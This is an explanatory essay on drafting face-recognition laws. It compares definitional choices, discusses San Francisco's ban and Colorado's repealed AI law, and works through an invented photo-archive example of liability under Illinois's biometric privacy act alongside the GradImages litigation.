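Broad wording has drawbacks, and some of them affect people who have done nothing questionable. The table compares the drafting choices by what each covers, what it misses and whom it burdens.

| Drafting choice | Catches | Misses | Harmless uses it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover software that "assists" identification by face | A shortlist from which an officer picks | Tracking by clothing or build | Phones that unlock by face, and apps that tell blind users who is in front of them |
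| Ban obtaining the results | Searches that police ask another agency to run | Tips that nobody requested | Sound leads from another police force |
| Name a known evasion, such as a short delay | That evasion, whatever the motive | Evasions nobody foresaw | Few |
| Judge connected programs together | A ranking divided among several programs | Connections that the regulator never sees | Simple tools inside a larger product |
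| Exempt listed minor tasks | Scoring, recommendations and profiling | Systems whose providers wrongly claim the exemption | Harmless tools that fit no listed task |
| Set a threshold by the weight of the output | Software that dominates the decision | Influential scores that share first place | Few |
| Set a threshold by the lack of human involvement | Rubber-stamping | Software that steers a real reviewer | Automatic decisions that work well |
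| Require records and audits of the whole process | Divided work, if the records are honest | Work that nobody records | Small firms with simple tools |

San Francisco's 2019 ban on face recognition covered "verifying" a person as well as identifying one. Within months, the city found that this wording affected ordinary phones, because its employees carried phones that unlocked by face. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2019) amended the ordinance that December. A department can now have a device with built-in face recognition if it needs the device for other work, did not buy it for that feature, can't delete the feature and doesn't use it. The amendment shows that broad wording can be repaired, but city employees were arguably breaking the law before it passed.

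Fair notice is a more serious objection to "assists", because the word has no obvious lower limit. A program that brightens a dark photograph helps an officer recognise the face in it. The supervisors probably did not mean to count this as assisting in identifying someone, but the program's maker would have to guess. This matters less in San Francisco because the ban binds city departments, which have lawyers and can ask before they buy. The word would be much harder to defend in a criminal statute that applied to everyone.

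Software that blurs faces is easier to protect. It has to find a face to hide it, so a rule against processing faces could cover a newspaper that blurs the bystanders in a photograph. A rule against *identifying* people wouldn't cover the newspaper, because the software blurs faces without determining whose they are.

The same distinction doesn't help an app that tells a blind woman which of her friends has just walked in. The app does what a stalker's app would do, so a rule can't separate the two by describing the technique. The difference is whether the people it recognises have agreed. A drafter can keep the broad definition and exempt systems that recognise only people who have enrolled themselves, as long as the system discards everyone else's scans. The woman still couldn't use the app to learn the name of a stranger who speaks to her, but sighted people can't learn that from a face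 either.

Some opponents of a ban prefer guidance. When San Francisco passed its ban, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that "good oversight and proper guidance" could ensure appropriate police use, as Fortune (2019) reported. Guidance would certainly have avoided the city's trouble with phones. But oversight depends on someone knowing about the searches, and in New Orleans even the police superintendent had not known that his detectives could get them.

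Colorado's 2024 AI law may be the best evidence against very broad drafting. Critics attacked its scope, its cost to businesses and its uncertainty, according to Byte Back. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, later called it "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time. The legislature postponed the law and then repealed it in May 2026, six weeks before it was due to take effect, so it never protected anyone.

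A legislature can reduce that risk by attaching light duties to broad definitions and keeping heavy duties for a narrower group. For example, it could require everyone whose software helps identify people to keep a log, which is a modest demand even if the rule covers some harmless tools. If it required all of them to get a licence, the burden would be large, and the makers of harmless tools would have good reason to fight it.

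## A worked example: naming people in a photo archive

Even a small company with simple software can face most of these tests at once. In this invented example, a company photographs conferences, fun runs and private parties in Illinois. Its archive holds 100,000 photographs containing 40,000 images of faces. Software computes a template for each face and sorts the faces into 3,000 clusters, and people have named 600 of the clusters. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each cluster shows a different Illinois resident and that nobody has signed a release.

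### The software's share of the work

Suppose a person needs 20 seconds to look at a face and type a name. Labelling all 40,000 face images one at a time would take about 222 hours, or five and a half working weeks. Labelling the 3,000 clusters would take about 17 hours, so the software removes about 92% of the work. The 20 seconds doesn't affect this percentage, because it applies to both methods and cancels out:

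share removed = 1 − (3,000 ÷ 40,000) = 92.5%

The saving depends heavily on what people do with each cluster. If someone spends an extra minute checking each cluster for faces the software put there by mistake, the job takes about 67 hours and the saving falls to 70%. Other ways of counting the software's contribution give more extreme answers. The software supplied none of the 600 names, but if it compared every face with every other, it made all of the roughly 800 million comparisons.

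The 92% figure shows that the software matters. A company that would never pay for 222 hours of typing might well pay for 17, so an investigator can cite the figure to rebut a company's claim that its software is a minor aid.

None of the courts discussed so far has used such a percentage as a test, and it would fit their tests badly. A company that stores face templates controls them whether its software saves 9% of the labour or 92%. The European Court of Justice came closest in *SCHUFA*, where it considered how strongly a bank drew on a credit score. But labour saved is a poor guide to the score's influence, because a bank clerk could spend hours on each file and still follow the score every time.

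### Four ways to add the names

The company could divide the naming in at least four ways. The table's rows on coverage and control apply BIPA. The other rows matter more under different rules, such as one that bars companies from naming people in photographs without consent or from letting software do it alone.

| Test | Staff name clusters on the company's server | Customers name clusters on their own phones | A contractor names clusters under instructions | A clerk accepts names the software suggests |
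|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage:** are the templates biometric identifiers? | Probably for the 600 with names; courts disagree about the other 2,400 | Courts disagree | Same as for staff | Probably for everyone the software can name; courts disagree about the rest |
| **Control:** does the company have the templates? | Yes | Probably not, if they stay on the phones; courts have disagreed | Yes, and the contractor may have them too | Yes |
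| **Human step:** is it real? | Yes, if staff can find out who people are | Yes | Depends on the instructions | No, if the clerk can't say no |
| **Attribution:** does the company answer for the naming? | Yes, its employees act for it | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, its employee acts for it |
| **Aggregation:** must a court combine separate acts? | No | Yes, and it might refuse | No, once the naming is attributed to the company | No |

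**Staff on the company's server.** The company gains little from this split, because the templates and the names are both on its computers. In the Samsung opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the Seventh Circuit described templates that stay on users' phones as far from the Act's "heartland". Its examples of the heartland included a restaurant chain that scanned employees' fingerprints and an amusement park that scanned season-ticket holders' fingerprints. An events company that stores face templates on its server looks more like those businesses than like Samsung.

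It is harder to say whether the 2,400 unnamed clusters count. They do under *Konow* and *Brown*, but Judge Jenkins took the narrower view in the 2024 Samsung ruling (also on FindLaw), following *Castelaz v. Estee Lauder*. The customers in *Castelaz* lost because they had not alleged that the company could identify them from their face scans, even with other information available to it. The events company may have plenty of such information, since conference guests wear name badges and runners wear numbers that match an entry list. If the company can readily use these to name people, their templates may count even if nobody has tried.

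The company might also argue that its templates aren't biometric *information* because they all come from photographs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) leaves information derived from excluded items, such as photographs, out of that category. But this exclusion doesn't apply to biometric *identifiers*, which include scans of face geometry, so the argument fails if a court treats the templates as identifiers.

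**Customers on their own phones.** The company sends each customer photographs, and an app on her phone scans and groups the faces. If the templates stay on the phone, the Seventh Circuit's Samsung ruling probably protects the company even if every scan counts. But *Hazlitt* reached the opposite result, and the Illinois Supreme Court hasn't ruled. The answer also changes if the company clusters the archive on its own server and sends customers the finished clusters to name, because it would then control 3,000 templates before any customer opened the app. It might also control any templates that the app copied to the company's server, as Apple's users say Photos does.

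Under a rule against naming people, the plaintiff would need to connect the company to the names its customers type. The *Akamai* patent test would probably not establish that connection, because customers can enjoy the sorted pictures without adding names. The plaintiff could instead cite *Beautiful Struggle*, which judged Baltimore's aerial photographs by what people could deduce from them, but that case limits the government, and a court might well refuse to extend it to a party photographer.

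**A contractor under instructions.** The company sends the clusters and a guest list to another firm, which returns the names. Under *Akamai*, the naming is easy to attribute to the company because it hired the firm to do it. The human step is real only if the contractor's workers have enough information to name people and may leave a cluster blank when they are unsure.

Bringing in a contractor can also add to the company's duties. Section 15(d) of BIPA forbids a company to disclose biometric data without consent, with exceptions such as warrants, so sending the templates may itself be a violation. The contractor can acquire duties too. In *Namuwonge v. Kronos* (2019), as Jenkins recounts, the plaintiff's allegation that her employer had passed fingerprint data to Kronos, a supplier, was enough for the court to accept that Kronos might possess it. A contractor that receives only photographs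 is in a better position, but the company still has its own duties.

Graduates have sued a real supplier of this kind, Candid Color Systems, which sells photographers software that finds every picture of a particular student at a graduation, according to the National Law Review's *Biometric Data Collection Leads to Class Action Lawsuit Under Illinois Privacy Law*. In June 2025 a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed the claim that Candid Color had unlawfully profited from their biometric data, because the graduates had not adequately alleged a particular injury. Bloomberg Law's *Candid Color Systems Narrows Privacy Suit Over Graduation Photos* (2025) reports that the court granted the company's motion to dismiss only in part.

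**The clerk approves suggested names.** The software needs named photos to suggest names, so suppose the company gives it the portraits that guests uploaded when they registered. It shows the clerk each cluster with a suggested name, and the clerk clicks to accept. At two seconds a click, all 3,000 clusters would take 100 minutes, so the software would have removed more than 99% of the original 222 hours of work.

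Unlike the clicker agents' clicks, the clerk's click doesn't help the company, because BIPA applies whether or not a person takes part. On the narrower reading of "identifier", suggesting names could even make the company's position worse. Its software can name anyone whose portrait it holds, so those people's templates probably count as identifiers even if the clerk never reaches them.

Under a rule that banned only fully automatic naming, the clerk's role might count as real human involvement if she could see the portrait, take her time and reject the name. An auditor could test this by inserting a few wrong suggestions and checking whether she rejected them.

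### What the company could owe

For collecting the templates without consent, the two readings of "identifier" give these totals at BIPA's lower and higher rates:

| Whose templates count | People | At $1,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the company can identify, if these are only the 600 it has named | 600 | $600,000 | $3 million |
| Everyone whose face the software scanned | 3,000 | $3 million | $15 million |

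The company made all 3,000 templates in the same way, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from whether the 2,400 people in unnamed clusters are counted. They are if every face scan counts, but not if a template counts only when the company can tell whose it is.

The lower count can rise even if nobody types another name. If the company could use badges and entry lists to identify 900 more people, a court using the narrower reading might count 1,500, and the range would become $1.5 million to $7.5 million. The plaintiffs would need evidence that the company could identify those people from its records, while under the broader reading they would mainly need to show that it scanned their faces.

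Like the shop that scanned its regulars before learning their names, the company could argue on the narrower reading that it wasn't collecting identifiers at the time. That argument is weaker against the duty to publish a retention policy, because that duty depends on possession. Once the company has attached names to 600 templates and kept them, it is hard to see how it doesn't possess identifiers.

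Before the 2024 amendment limited repeated recoveries, separate claims for each of the 40,000 face scans could have totaled between $40 million and $200 million.

The new limit may allow more than one payment per person. Benesch's *BIPA Game Changer* (2026) describes it as a single recovery per person *per violation type*, and the amendment deals with collection and disclosure separately. If the company also sent the templates to a contractor without consent, each person might therefore recover twice. The range would then be $1.2 million to $6 million for 600 people and $6 million to $30 million for 3,000, plus lawyers' fees.

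The number of people would also differ from the number of clusters. Someone who wore sunglasses at one event may have two clusters, while twins may share one. BIPA awards damages per person, so the plaintiffs couldn't calculate them by multiplying the cluster count by $1,000.

Getting consent would have been much cheaper. The Act accepts an electronic signature, so the company could have asked for a release with each ticket sale, as long as the form gave the required notice. If a guest's partner never saw the form, the company would need to get a release from the partner too, or avoid scanning the partner's face.

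### The Illinois graduates' case

A real photography company faces similar claims. Joshua Gaertner graduated from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville in May 2023 and sued the companies behind GradImages two months later. GradImages says it photographs nearly 2 million graduates a year, according to his complaint, *Gaertner v. Commemorative Brands, Inc* (2023).

The complaint alleges that GradImages photographs each graduate crossing the stage as someone reads out their name, and links the name to the face. Its software then makes a face template and looks for the same face in candid pictures from the day. GradImages emails the graduate an offer to buy the pictures, and anyone can find them on its website by searching for the graduate's name, school and year. Gaertner's mother bought at least one of the pictures.

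People supply the names here too, but they do so before the software scans anything. If the allegations are true, GradImages knew whose faces it was scanning, so the graduates' templates should count on either reading. Unlike Samsung, it also allegedly used the templates for its own sales.

The candid pictures are more like the invented archive. They can include grandparents and friends whose names nobody read out, and according to the complaint, the software makes templates of the faces in those pictures to find the graduates. The grandparents' templates also count under the broader reading, but probably not under the narrower one unless GradImages has some other way to identify them.

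In early 2026 Judge Stephen McGlynn allowed the graduates to sue as a class, as Law360's *Illinois Graduate Class Certified In BIPA Case Against Ceremony Photographer* (2026) reports. According to Bloomberg Law's *Biometric Privacy Case Against GradImages to Proceed as Class* (2026), one of the core questions was whether GradImages had obtained their data through a uniform face recognition process. McGlynn certified the class despite the need to check whether each person was an Illinois resident. He did not decide whether GradImages broke the law.

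GradImages has another possible defence, because BIPA exempts contractors while they work for a state agency or local government. Bloomberg Law's *GradImages Stuck With Biometric Data Suit From Illinois Students* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the court declined to decide at that early stage whether the exemption applied. The complaint lists both state universities and private ones, such as DePaul. If the exemption covers work for state universities, their graduates could lose while DePaul's win, even though the same software scanned their faces. The invented events company could use the same defence for a fun run that a city hired it to photograph, but not for a private party.
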